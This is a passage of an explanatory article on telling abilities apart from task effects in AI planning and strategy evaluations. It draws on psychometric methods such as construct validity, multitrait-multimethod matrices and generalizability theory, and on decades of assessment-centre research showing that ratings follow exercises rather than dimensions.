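# Task effects and trait measurement in tests of AI strategic and planning ability

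## How to tell an ability from the task used to test it

Researchers test planning and strategic reasoning in AI systems by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Planning means working out a sequence of steps that reaches a goal, and strategic reasoning means choosing well when the outcome also depends on someone else's choices. A score records how one model did on one task, but the people who use it usually want to know how the model would do on tasks it hasn't been given. Psychologists have worked on this problem with human test takers for over a century, and AI researchers have recently begun to borrow their methods.

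Suppose a model gets good deals in a negotiation game and builds a good timetable for a fleet of lorries. From these scores, an evaluator could report that the model is good at this negotiation game and this kind of timetable. An evaluator who instead reports that the model has strategic ability and planning ability is also making a prediction about every other negotiation and scheduling problem, and two good results cannot support that prediction by themselves.

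The difference between an ability and the task used to test it matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm, such as running a cyberattack. Developers use these evaluations to decide on safeguards or release. Evaluators cannot stage the real harm or list every route to it, so they use substitute tasks. A low score on these tasks is reassuring only if the system would also perform poorly in the situations they stand for. That is a claim about the system's ability, and developers' safety thresholds depend on it. Regulators also use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, point out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act names benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and warn that benchmarks could create a false sense of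 security if they miss the risk itself.

### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account of the problem. A construct is an attribute that people cannot observe directly and instead infer from performance. One of the paper's examples is the "ability to plan experiments". Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim that it measures the intended construct.

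Some uses of a test don't require separating the ability from the task. An employer may want to know only whether applicants who do well on a block puzzle also do well on the assembly line, and for that the employer need only correlate the two. Claiming that the puzzle measures planning requires more evidence, because no single outcome or agreed list of tasks completely defines planning.

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of lawlike statements that tie it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Claiming that a test measures planning therefore implies predictions, for instance that its scores will correlate with scores on other planning tests and much less with vocabulary. They cite the psychologist Porteus, who found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on a maze test but no worse on conventional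 verbal tests, and argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of "planfulness". The finding supports his claim, but it would also fit a maze that measures spatial skill, if the surgery had harmed that instead. One confirmed prediction therefore rarely settles what a test measures. Failed predictions are ambiguous too. When two supposed planning tests do not correlate, either test may be flawed, or planning may not be a single ability.

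They also want an estimate of how far a test measures an ability, whereas most people want a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16 per cent of its reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, about 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity. That share is therefore somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent. Realistic ranges for AI tests would often be wider.

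Salaudeen and colleagues compare two claims someone might base on a model's success at International Mathematical Olympiad problems: that it can also solve textbook linear algebra, and that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The second claim requires a much larger inference. Because the same score can be good evidence for the first claim and poor evidence for the second, it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid or invalid without specifying the claim it is meant to support.

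### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a procedure. A trait, in their vocabulary, is an ability or disposition that is supposed to show itself across different tasks. Every test combines a trait with some particular way of measuring it. A score on a multiple-choice planning test reflects planning and also skill at multiple choice, and a researcher with only that test cannot pull the two apart. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for at least two traits, at least two methods for each, and a table of all the correlations among the resulting scores. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores move in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) They check the table against four requirements, in this order:

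1. Scores for the same trait from different methods correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. These same-trait correlations are higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. They are also higher than the correlations between different traits that share a method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

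The first requirement concerns convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same trait agree. The other three concern discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits agree less than measures of the same trait.

When Campbell and Fiske reviewed published data, they found that the measurement method usually accounted for more of the variance than the trait did. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates' ratings of courtesy therefore mostly reflected something other than courtesy in particular.

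In tests of AI, the "method" side of the table can be the manner of measurement, such as the answer format or the grader, or the task itself, such as a negotiation or a routing problem. Variation due to the manner of measurement is a method effect. A task effect is variation that is specific to one task and does not carry over to other tasks meant to measure the same trait.

Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske analyzed data from a test of "social intelligence" in two ways. The correlations completely failed to support social intelligence as a separate ability. But when comprehension and vocabulary were treated as the traits, and social and abstract content as the methods, the same correlations gave some support for those traits. Similarly, a researcher measuring planning would treat a strong "negotiation effect"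 as interference, while a researcher measuring negotiating skill would treat it as a finding.

The requirements are still used more as rules of thumb than as a finished statistical method. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that raw correlations include measurement error and that the original rules came without significance tests. Statisticians have built models to replace the rules, but the one closest to Campbell and Fiske's logic often fails to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data designed to suit it, and experts disagree on which alternative to use.

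### Three patterns in an invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an evaluator gives a large group of AI models two tasks: a negotiation, and a logistics problem in which a rival firm competes for the same warehouse slots. The evaluator scores each transcript for planning (did the steps fit together and reach the goal?) and for anticipating the opponent (did the model foresee what the other side would do?). This gives four scores per model and six correlations between pairs of scores, which fall into three kinds.

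| Correlation between scores for | Trait pattern | Task pattern | General-factor pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different tasks | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Different traits, same task | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Different traits, different tasks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If the results fit the trait pattern, the evaluator can treat planning as an ability that carries over from one task to another and differs from anticipation. The evaluator could reasonably forecast a model's planning on a third task, but only roughly, because at a correlation of 0.60 one planning score accounts for just 36 per cent of the variance in the other.

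In the task pattern, a model that planned well in the negotiation very probably also anticipated well there, but the evaluator knows little about its planning in the logistics problem. An honest evaluator would report a negotiation score and a logistics score and drop the words "planning" and "anticipation". Assessment centres, which rate job candidates on several qualities across simulated work exercises, have tended to produce this pattern for over forty years. The scores are still useful to anyone who cares about negotiation itself, but poor planning on the tested task gives a safety evaluator little reassurance about planning anywhere else.

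In the general-factor pattern, the two planning scores correlate at 0.80, but they correlate just as strongly with the anticipation scores, so the result is easy to misread as a successful test of planning. A general factor is a single dimension of overall ability that accounts for most of the correlation among many tests. The evaluator can use it to rank models and to forecast that a model near the top will do well on the next similar test, but cannot call it planning. Correlations between supposedly different traits can be high enough to count against a test.

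It can also be unclear what a general factor consists of. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, a general factor accounted for about 61 per cent of the systematic variance, the form of the question for about 21 per cent and the subject matter for about 11 per cent. The general factor might have been real competence, perhaps from experience in industrial workshops. It might equally have come from things all the questions shared, such as the multiple-choice format, or from differences in how hard people tried. Campbell and Fiske said it could not be interpreted without methods that differed more and traits that were more independent. An AI evaluator who ran all four scores through one harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) and one automatic grader would have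 the same problem interpreting a general factor.

### What averaging over tasks can repair

A single task is a poor guide to ability, so the natural remedy is to average scores over many tasks. Analysts can estimate how much this helps with generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics. They start from a table of scores, with a row for each AI model and a column for each task, and split the variation in scores into variance components. One component reflects differences in the models' overall strength, and another reflects differences in the tasks' difficulty. The rest is the model-by-task interaction, the part of a model's score on a task that neither its overall strength nor the task's difficulty explains. When this part is large, the models rank differently on different tasks.

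The person-by-task component can also be close to zero. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, uses made-up data on soldiers who are timed as they load a revolver, clear a stoppage and unload it. Soldiers who are fast at one of these tasks are fast at the others, and the soldier-by-task component is zero. Who holds the stopwatch has a much larger effect on the recorded times.

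For ranking models that all take the same tasks, difficulty cancels out, because a hard task lowers everybody. What remains in a model's average over n tasks is its overall strength plus the mean of n interaction terms. If those terms are independent, the variance of their mean is one nth of the variance of a single term. The reliability of the ranking is then

$$\frac{\text{var(model)}}{\text{var(model)} + \text{var(model-by-task)}/n}$$

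If the two variances are equal, this gives 0.50 for one task, 0.80 for four and 0.91 for ten. The interaction variance includes random variation between runs, unless the evaluator repeats each task and estimates that variation separately.

The same reasoning extends to other sources of error. In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) gives the example of a hypothetical writing test in which the variance between people is 0.25, the person-by-prompt component is 0.15, the person-by-rater component is 0.04, and the remainder is 0.12. With three essay prompts and two raters, the last three shrink to 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, so the reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. If the decision depends on an absolute score rather than on rank, as it does with safety thresholds, the difficulty of the prompts and the severity of the raters also count as error, and the figure falls to 0.68.

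Test results support a claim about a domain only if the tasks are a random sample from that domain. Ten negotiation games drawn from one generator can support a claim about that generator's negotiation games, but not about planning in general. Adding more games from the same generator doesn't fix this, because the effects of whatever the games have in common don't average out.

AI data already show that adding tasks of the same sort can improve reliability only so far. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied a fuller version of the formula to nine benchmarks for AI agents, with a separate term for each model's fit with particular harnesses. The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across the benchmarks. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same sort would have raised it by at most about 0.10. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web,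 it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the uncertainty there came from the harness and not from the choice of tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised projected reliability much more, from about 0.44 to 0.75. Absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

These estimates need a decent number of models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar analysis of five models on four safety benchmarks. The model-by-benchmark interaction made up about 59 per cent of the variance. The estimated reliability was 0.25, but its interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether reliability was low or high.

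A reliable planning score can still mostly measure general strength, as the invented example shows. In the task pattern, planning scores from different tasks correlate at 0.25, so the interaction variance is three times the model variance. An average over twelve tasks would reach a reliability of 0.80, while in the trait pattern three tasks would be enough. If each score is a simple sum of general strength, the trait, the task and a leftover, then general strength's share of the variance is the correlation between scores that share neither trait nor task, which is 0.20. Planning adds only the remaining 0.05. The twelve-task "planning" average would therefore rank models reliably, but four fifths of its reliable variance would come from general strength. In the trait pattern, planning accounts for 0.40 and general strength for 0.20. Reliability can be high in both cases, so an evaluator who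 measures only one trait cannot tell them apart.

### Factor analysis and item response theory

Factor analysis does this kind of splitting for many tests at once. The analyst looks for a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would reproduce the table of correlations. Each test gets a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the test's scores follow that factor. One factor would be enough for the general-factor pattern above. For the task pattern, the analyst would find a negotiation factor and a logistics factor.

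Researchers have to name the factors that factor analysis finds, and the names can be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a tester who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities all load on one large factor, and who decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words. The tester then finds that a block-design puzzle, with instructions given in mime, also loads heavily on that factor. The tester has to drop the verbal label, even though the correlations behind it still hold.

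Theory also affects where an analyst should expect planning to fit among other abilities. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends that researchers write down the network of expected relations before they build a benchmark, starting from an established theory of human abilities. That theory has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities above them and a general factor at the top. Planning problems are at the bottom, as one of several kinds of reasoning task. If language models were organised the same way, planning scores should correlate substantially with logic puzzle scores, and an evaluator should not treat the overlap as a defect. Freiesleben accepts that the structure in language models may differ.

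Item response theory is a family of statistical models that work with individual questions. From a record of right and wrong answers, the analyst estimates an ability θ for each test taker and a difficulty b for each question, both on one scale. In the simplest version,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. The chance is about 73 per cent if their ability is one unit above the difficulty, and about 12 per cent if it is two units below. Other versions add a number for how sharply each question separates strong test takers from weak ones. The method lets analysts compare AI models that answered different questions, as long as enough questions or models overlap to link the scale. But the common versions give each test taker a single ability. If a model is unusually good at negotiation,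 it will get more negotiation questions right than that ability predicts, but analysts will only notice this if they check how well the model's answers fit.

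## Assessment centres: ratings that followed the exercise

An assessment centre is a procedure for judging people, usually candidates for a management job. Over a day or more, the candidates complete several simulated work tasks, called exercises, while trained assessors watch. After each exercise, an assessor rates the candidate on several dimensions, such as decision making or leadership. Most dimensions are rated in more than one exercise, so a centre's records form a ready-made multitrait-multimethod matrix, with dimensions as the traits and exercises as the methods.

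*Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024) traces assessment centres to the German armed forces, which began selecting officers this way in the late 1920s. During the Second World War the US Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA, used a version of the method to choose spies and saboteurs. Its psychologists rated traits such as leadership and emotional stability across several situations. In one, candidates had to build a small structure while stooges undermined and criticised them. Civilian employers adopted the method slowly at first, and only 12 organisations ran centres in 1969. *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) put the number at more than 2,000.

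### One candidate's rating sheet

Petrides, Weinstein and colleagues (2010), in *An investigation into assessment centre validity, fairness, and selection drivers*, describe a typical modern centre that a national distribution company in Britain ran to choose and develop lower-level managers. The company drew the exercises and dimensions from interviews with people who did the job, their managers and other experts. Candidates received a description of both two weeks before the day. Assessors took a one-week course covering observation, report writing and common rating errors.

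Each candidate completed an in-tray and scheduling exercise, a briefing, a role play, a numerical test and two interviews. One assessor rated the briefing and the first interview, and another rated the role play and the second interview. Each assessor wrote down what the candidate did, then compared the notes with descriptions of very poor behaviour (Grade 1), adequate behaviour (Grade 3) and excellent behaviour (Grade 5), and gave a preliminary grade on each dimension. At the end of the day the assessors met to agree on final grades. A candidate could pass with one Grade 2 if all the other grades were 3 or above.

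The sheet below uses the company's grid of dimensions and exercises, but the candidate and the grades are invented. It leaves out the numerical test, which has its own scale.

| Dimension | In-tray | Briefing | Role play | Interview 1 | Interview 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing resources | 2 | | | 3 | | 2.5 |
| Making decisions | 2 | | | 3 | | 2.5 |
| Written communication | 3 | | | | | 3.0 |
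| Satisfying customers | 2 | | | 4 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Improving business | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | | 3.0 |
| Oral communication | | 3 | 4 | | | 3.5 |
| Managing others | | 3 | 4 | | 3 | 3.3 |
| Managing self | | 4 | 4 | | 3 | 3.7 |
| Building relationships | | | 5 | | 4 | 4.5 |

Suppose that in the in-tray exercise this candidate overlooks a clash between two deliveries and draws up a schedule with no slack. The assessor gives a 2 for managing resources, the dimension closest to planning (the company's definition includes scheduling activities, anticipating future needs and planning for contingencies). The assessor also gives a 2 for the candidate's decisions, because they rest on the bad schedule, and a 2 for customer service, because deliveries will be late. In the role play, the same candidate handles a difficult colleague well and gets a 4 or 5 on everything. If the assessors keep these 2s, the candidate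 fails.

Centres commonly score each dimension by averaging along its row. By that method, this candidate looks weak at managing resources (2.5) and strong at building relationships (4.5), and a feedback report would probably recommend a course in planning. But no exercise covers both dimensions, so the gap could simply mean that the candidate did badly on the in-tray and well in the role play. Four exercises cover improving business, and the candidate's ratings for it, 2, 3, 4 and 3, rise and fall with the other ratings in each column.

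An employer can't tell from one sheet whether that reading is right, because the candidate may really be poor at planning and good with people. To find out, researchers need to check, across many candidates, whether people who do well on a dimension in one exercise also do well on it in another.

### Sackett and Dreher's three organisations

The psychologists Paul Sackett and George Dreher ran that check in 1982, in *Constructs and Assessment Center Dimensions*. They obtained ratings from a multinational firm and a state civil service commission, both choosing upper-level managers, and from a retailer choosing store managers. Schneider (1990), in *Understanding Assessment Center Dimension and Exercise Constructs*, gives the average correlations between pairs of ratings:

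| Organisation | Candidates | Same dimension, different exercises | Different dimensions, same exercise | Different dimensions, different exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational firm | 86 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| State civil service | 311 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Retailer | 162 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

At the multinational, a candidate's rating on a dimension such as leadership in one exercise barely predicted their rating on it in another, but it predicted their other ratings in the same exercise fairly well. The 0.07 for ratings of the same dimension in different exercises was barely higher than the 0.06 for ratings that shared neither dimension nor exercise, so sharing a dimension made almost no difference to how closely two ratings were related. The civil service ratings followed much the same pattern.

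The retailer's 0.51 is weaker evidence for the dimensions than it looks, because ratings that shared neither a dimension nor an exercise still correlated at 0.45. Sharing a dimension added only about 0.06. Schneider attributes the high correlations to halo, an assessor's tendency to let one overall impression colour every rating. Large differences in all-round ability among the store managers would produce the same pattern, so the correlations can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the retailer's assessors were mostly ranking candidates from better to worse, with a further boost or penalty for each exercise.

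Sackett and Dreher also ran a factor analysis on each set of ratings. If the centres worked as their designers intended, ratings of one dimension from different exercises should have loaded on the same factor. In all three organisations the factors matched the exercises instead.

Critics objected that the analysis was inappropriate and that the three centres were unrepresentative. In *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings*, Sackett and Harris (1988) replied to both objections. They obtained two new sets of ratings and reanalysed three that other researchers had published, and exercise factors predominated in all five. Exercise factors still predominated when they switched from exploratory to confirmatory factor analysis. In exploratory analysis, the factors are derived from the correlations among the ratings. In confirmatory analysis, the analyst specifies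 beforehand which ratings belong to which factor and tests how well that structure fits.

Using the newer method, Sackett and Harris found dimension factors in three of the four data sets they tested for them. However, the ratings that loaded on a dimension factor consistently loaded more heavily on an exercise factor. The centres may therefore have measured the dimensions to a small extent, but an employer would have learned more from a single rating about how the candidate did in that exercise than about the dimension being rated.

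### The replications

Other researchers were finding the same thing in centres for quite different jobs. Robertson, Gratton and Sharpley published results from four organisations in 1987, and in the same year Bycio, Alvares and Hahn analysed ratings of 1,170 candidates from a centre for manufacturing supervisors. Archambeau had reported a small study in 1979, before Sackett and Dreher. Silverman and colleagues followed in 1986 with candidates for department manager at a store, half of whom got their ratings in the usual way, after each exercise. Schneider collected the averages:

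| Study and candidates | Number | Same dimension, different exercises | Different dimensions, same exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archambeau | 29 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Silverman and colleagues, rated after each exercise | 45 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Robertson and colleagues, bank branch managers | 41 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Robertson and colleagues, oil company recruits | 48 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Robertson and colleagues, food company recruits | 84 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
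| Robertson and colleagues, retail branch managers | 49 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Bycio and colleagues, manufacturing supervisors | 1,170 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Most of these samples are small, and a single correlation from 40 or 50 people is imprecise. But the gap runs in the same direction in every sample, and it is among the widest in the largest one. Except among the retail branch managers, the same-dimension correlations are well above the 0.07 and 0.11 found at the multinational and the civil service. This doesn't necessarily mean the dimensions were measured better, because most of the studies did not report the correlation between ratings that shared neither a dimension nor an exercise. Without it, we can't tell how much of a figure like 0.36 reflects the dimension and how much reflects overall performance.

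Bycio and colleagues modelled ratings from a centre that was supposed to measure eight abilities in five exercises. When they fitted a model with eight ability factors and five exercise factors, some of the estimated correlations between abilities were above 1, which is impossible. They then merged the abilities into five and compared the result with two simpler models, one with a single general ability plus the exercises and one with only the exercises. None of the three was clearly the best. The assessors evidently hadn't distinguished among eight abilities, but it was unclear from the data whether they had rated one general ability or none.

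The British distribution company is a tougher test, because its centre followed the advice that had built up by then. Assessors had training and written descriptions of good and bad behaviour, and they rated no more than five dimensions in any exercise. Petrides and colleagues predicted that under these conditions ratings would depend more on the dimension than on the exercise. But across 487 candidates, ratings of the same dimension in different exercises correlated at 0.29 on average, and ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise at 0.57.

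Managing resources had the lowest correlation of any dimension, at 0.21. Candidates' ratings for it in the in-tray exercise accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variance in their ratings for it in the first interview. An interviewer who asks about managing resources and an assessor who reads a schedule may be looking at different things. Building relationships had the highest correlation, at 0.43, but the same assessor rated it in both the role play and the second interview, so some of that agreement may come from one person's opinion of the candidate affecting both ratings.

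The factor analysis produced an unusually clean set of five factors, one for each exercise except the numerical test. All 22 ratings loaded on the factor for their own exercise, with loadings between 0.48 and 0.91, and no rating loaded above 0.22 on any other factor. Ratings of "improving business", for example, came from four exercises and loaded on four different factors. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, so candidates who did well in one exercise tended to do well in the others. An employer could make some use of this consistency, but only as a measure of overall performance.

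Lievens (1998) reviewed the field in *Factors which improve the construct validity of assessment centers* and described the pattern as a consistent finding. Dewberry reports that almost all later studies, from countries including the United States, China, Australia and the United Kingdom, also attribute more of the variance to exercises than to dimensions.

### Good predictions, doubtful diagnoses

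Assessment centres survived mainly because their overall ratings predict how well people will do. Gaugler and colleagues pooled 107 correlations from 50 studies between the overall rating and a later measure of success, such as a supervisor's judgement or promotion. The average was 0.37 after correcting for unreliable measures of success and for the narrow range of people on whom employers had later data. Before correction, individual correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.78. More recent estimates are lower. *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection*, a white paper from Hudson Solutions, a company in the field, cites newer work by Sackett and colleagues that puts assessment centres at 0.29, close to cognitive ability tests at 0.31 and work samples at 0.33.

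An overall rating can predict job performance even if none of the dimensions corresponds to a real trait. The exercises imitate parts of the job, so someone who handles the in-tray, the briefing and the role play well will probably handle similar work well. That is enough for an employer who only wants to know whom to hire. But this approach requires knowing the job in advance and being able to imitate it, which is rarely possible in dangerous-capability evaluations.

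But many employers also run centres to develop their existing staff, and for that they need to know what each person is good and bad at. The distribution company wrote a feedback report for every internal candidate, with suggestions for improving on particular dimensions. If the dimension scores mostly reflect which exercises went well, people who follow such a report may work on the wrong things.

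Fleenor (1996), in *Constructs and developmental assessment centers*, tested a centre of this kind with 102 public sector managers. The factors in the ratings again corresponded to the exercises. Fleenor also compared the ratings with measures of the managers' personality and with ratings of their performance at work, and did not find the relationships that the dimensions implied. He concluded that there was little evidence that the centre had identified the weaknesses the managers needed to fix. These comparisons count more heavily against the dimension scores than the correlations among the ratings alone, because they use measures from outside the centre, but they come from a single centre. *New Evidence On the Construct Validity of Diagnostic Assessment Centers* (1997), subtitled "The Findings May Not Be So Troubling After All", took a milder view after comparing four models of the ratings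 from a diagnostic centre.

The findings also weakened a common defence of assessment centres. Employers often justify a centre by pointing out that its exercises resemble the job, an argument known as content validity. Sackett and Dreher thought this resemblance alone could not justify a score for something as abstract as leadership. Neidig and Neidig disputed that inconsistent ratings threatened the argument. Sackett and Dreher (1984) replied in *Situation specificity of behavior and assessment center validation strategies* that if behaviour really does change with the situation, rating dimensions requires too complicated a judgement to be justified by the exercises' resemblance to the job.

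They proposed a different sort of centre, in which the employer would identify the critical roles in a manager's job, design an exercise to simulate each one, and score how effective the candidate was in it. Robertson and colleagues came to a similar view in 1987, and Petrides and colleagues suggested that employers either stop using dimension ratings or base their feedback on what people did in each exercise. The invented candidate would then hear that the delivery schedule had a clash and no slack, but nothing about a general weakness in managing resources.

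## Assessment centres: why exercises dominate and whether averaging helps

Psychologists have offered two main explanations for why ratings vary with the exercise. One is that assessors make mistakes, often because a badly designed centre overloads them. The other is that assessors are accurate, and candidates really do perform better in some exercises than in others. Better training or simpler rating forms could reduce assessor error, but if performance itself varies, more accurate ratings will only show the variation more clearly. Similarly, when an AI model's planning score changes from task to task, either the grader or the model's planning may be inconsistent.

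### Attempts to fix the ratings

An assessor watching a group discussion has to listen, take notes, sort each candidate's behaviour into dimensions and grade it. An overloaded assessor may be more prone to halo. *Trying to Understand the Different Pieces of the Construct Validity Puzzle* (Lievens, 2002) lists the remedies researchers had tried. They gave assessors fewer dimensions to rate, chose dimensions easier to tell apart, supplied checklists of behaviour, let assessors pause and rewind video recordings, and had each assessor follow one dimension through all exercises. Most of these changes improved the ratings somewhat. Training assessors to apply a common standard also helped.

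But several researchers, including Fleenor, followed much of this advice when designing a centre and still found little sign of the dimensions in the ratings. Dewberry adds that ratings still reflected the exercises even when assessors waited until a candidate had finished every exercise before agreeing on a rating for each dimension.

A more direct check on assessor error is to have two people rate the same performance independently. *Clarifying the Contribution of Assessee-, Dimension-, Exercise-, and Assessor-Related Effects* (Putka and Hoffman, 2013) analyses such ratings from a large US government organisation, which ran a centre in 2002, 2006 and 2008 to choose first-line supervisors. The 633 candidates each completed three or four exercises. A different pair of assessors, who had each had 32 hours of training, watched each exercise, and both graded the candidate before discussing it.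 One assessor's ratings had an average reliability of 0.76, and the mean of two assessors' ratings had a reliability of 0.87.

Assessor disagreement could explain little of the variation in candidates' ratings between exercises. Ratings of the same dimension in different exercises correlated at about 0.22. The standard correction for unreliable ratings, dividing by the reliability (here 0.87), raises the correlation only to about 0.25. Even if assessors had been perfectly consistent, candidates' ratings on a dimension would still have changed a great deal between exercises.

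Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, though. Two assessors might both like a candidate who opens confidently and then rate everything that follows too highly. To rule that out, a researcher has to know how the candidate actually performed.

### Candidates who followed a script

Lievens solved this problem by filming actors as candidates for a job as district sales manager. With help from two experienced assessors, he wrote word-for-word scripts for four candidates, setting each one's level on three dimensions. Each candidate gave a sales presentation and took part in a group discussion. Five professional assessors then checked the films by rating the candidates on a five-point scale. Candidate 1 averaged 4.4 for listening in the presentation and 4.2 in the discussion, but 3.0 and 3.2 for problem analysis. Candidate 3 averaged 1.8 for initiative in the presentation and 3.4 in the discussion.

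Lievens showed the films to 26 psychologists, 20 managers and 27 students who had received two hours of training. For each candidate, he calculated how much of the variance in the ratings came from differences between dimensions and how much from differences between exercises.

| Candidate | Scripted performance | Variance from dimensions | Variance from exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better on one dimension than on others, alike in both exercises | 31% | 3% |
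| 2 | Poor on every dimension in both exercises | 0% | 3% |
| 3 | Similar across dimensions, better in the discussion | 7% | 30% |
| 4 | Different across dimensions, better in the discussion | 16% | 9% |

The assessors' ratings mostly matched the scripts. Exercises affected the ratings of Candidate 3 most, and that effect was correct. They affected Candidate 4's ratings less than Lievens had planned, but the professionals who checked the films had also seen less change in that candidate than he intended.

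The psychologists and managers rated the candidates more accurately than the students did. For Candidate 3, exercises accounted for 46 per cent of the variance in the psychologists' ratings and 41 per cent in the managers', but only 14 per cent in the students'. Candidate 1 performed alike in both exercises, yet exercises accounted for 16 per cent of the variance in the students' ratings, against 2 per cent or less for the other two groups. More skilled assessors can therefore produce a larger exercise effect if the candidate's performance really changes between exercises.

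Four short films cannot show how often real candidates resemble Candidate 3, and the assessors disagreed considerably about some performances. But only Candidate 1 had a profile that would let a centre's ratings meet Campbell and Fiske's requirements. If most real candidates are more like the other three, even accurate ratings will fail those requirements.

### Lance's case against dimensions

Lance (2008) took this argument furthest in *Why Assessment Centers Do Not Work the Way They Are Supposed To*. After reviewing 25 years of research, he concluded that candidates' behaviour is inherently specific to the exercise. Like Sackett and Dreher, he recommended that centres score performance in each exercise instead of dimensions. He drew partly on work he had published with colleagues in 2000, which showed that exercise factors correlated with outside measures such as cognitive ability tests.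 Random rating error could not produce such a correlation, although a shared preference for articulate candidates might.

The journal published ten replies, nearly all critical. Some critics blamed unreliable assessors or badly run centres. Others thought that centres had chosen the wrong dimensions, or that a single grade was too limited a measure of something as broad as leadership. Critics also made the practical objection that employers want to know about qualities that carry over to new situations, and can learn little about those from a score for one role play.

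Dewberry checked the replies against later data and found that most no longer held. Putka and Hoffman's assessors were reliable and well trained, they judged each dimension on several behaviours, and their dimensions closely resembled six that some of the critics had recommended. The ratings still barely reflected the dimensions. The practical objection is harder to dismiss, but it explains why employers would like dimension scores to work and is not evidence that they do.

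One reply, by Connelly and colleagues, does count against Lance's wording. They pointed out that candidates are partly consistent across exercises and argued that something stable must explain this. The consistency is real, but whether it is attributed to the dimensions depends on how an analyst divides up the variance.

### Three pooled estimates that disagree

Three teams tried to settle the matter by fitting confirmatory factor models to ratings from many earlier centres. Lievens and Conway published their estimates in 2001, Lance and colleagues in 2004, and Bowler and Woehr in 2006. Putka and Hoffman set the results side by side:

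| Pooled analysis | Dimensions | General performance | Exercises | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lievens and Conway | 34% | no separate factor | 34% | 32% |
| Lance and colleagues | no separate factors | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Bowler and Woehr | 22% | no separate factor | 33% | 45% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the teams treated all-round performance, the tendency of some candidates to do well at everything. Lievens and Conway used a model without exercise factors, in which the unexplained parts of ratings could correlate within an exercise but not between exercises. Any agreement between exercises therefore counted as dimension variance, even if it arose because some candidates were good at everything.

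Lance and colleagues used one general factor and a factor for each exercise, so their model could not attribute variance to separate dimensions. They also let the exercise factors correlate, so some of the agreement between exercises could count as exercise variance. Bowler and Woehr let the dimension factors correlate with each other, and the exercise factors correlate with each other, so differences in all-round performance could count as either dimension or exercise variance.

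In the data behind Bowler and Woehr's estimate, ratings of the same dimension in different exercises correlated at 0.25 on average, and ratings that shared neither dimension nor exercise at 0.20. Sharing a dimension added only 0.05, yet dimensions accounted for 22 per cent of the variance in the model. Most of that 22 per cent probably reflects all-round performance.

In a 2007 simulation, Lance, Woehr and Meade found that the model with one general factor often performed best even when they had built several dimensions into the data. The model with separate dimensions often failed to give a usable solution even when it was the true one. Researchers who kept only the models that gave usable solutions would therefore tend to conclude that dimensions did not exist.

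Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues (2011), in *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers*, modelled ratings using exercises, broad dimensions and a general factor together. They formed the broad dimensions by grouping narrow ones, so that analysis and judgement, for example, became two measures of one wider skill. On this view, a high correlation between ratings of leadership and persuasiveness is a sign that both measure the same broad skill, rather than a failure to tell two skills apart. The model fitted ratings from four independent samples, but the shares of variance explained by dimensions and exercises varied widely among them.

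### Separating the sources

Even that model left some sources mixed together. Most factor analyses start with a single grade for each dimension in each exercise, from one assessor or averaged over several. An analyst then can't tell whether an odd grade reflects one assessor's opinion or something the candidate really did. Putka and Hoffman used their paired ratings to separate the two with generalizability theory. This table gives their estimates for a single rating and for a dimension score averaged over three exercises:

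| Source of differences between candidates | One rating | Average over three exercises |
|---|---|---|
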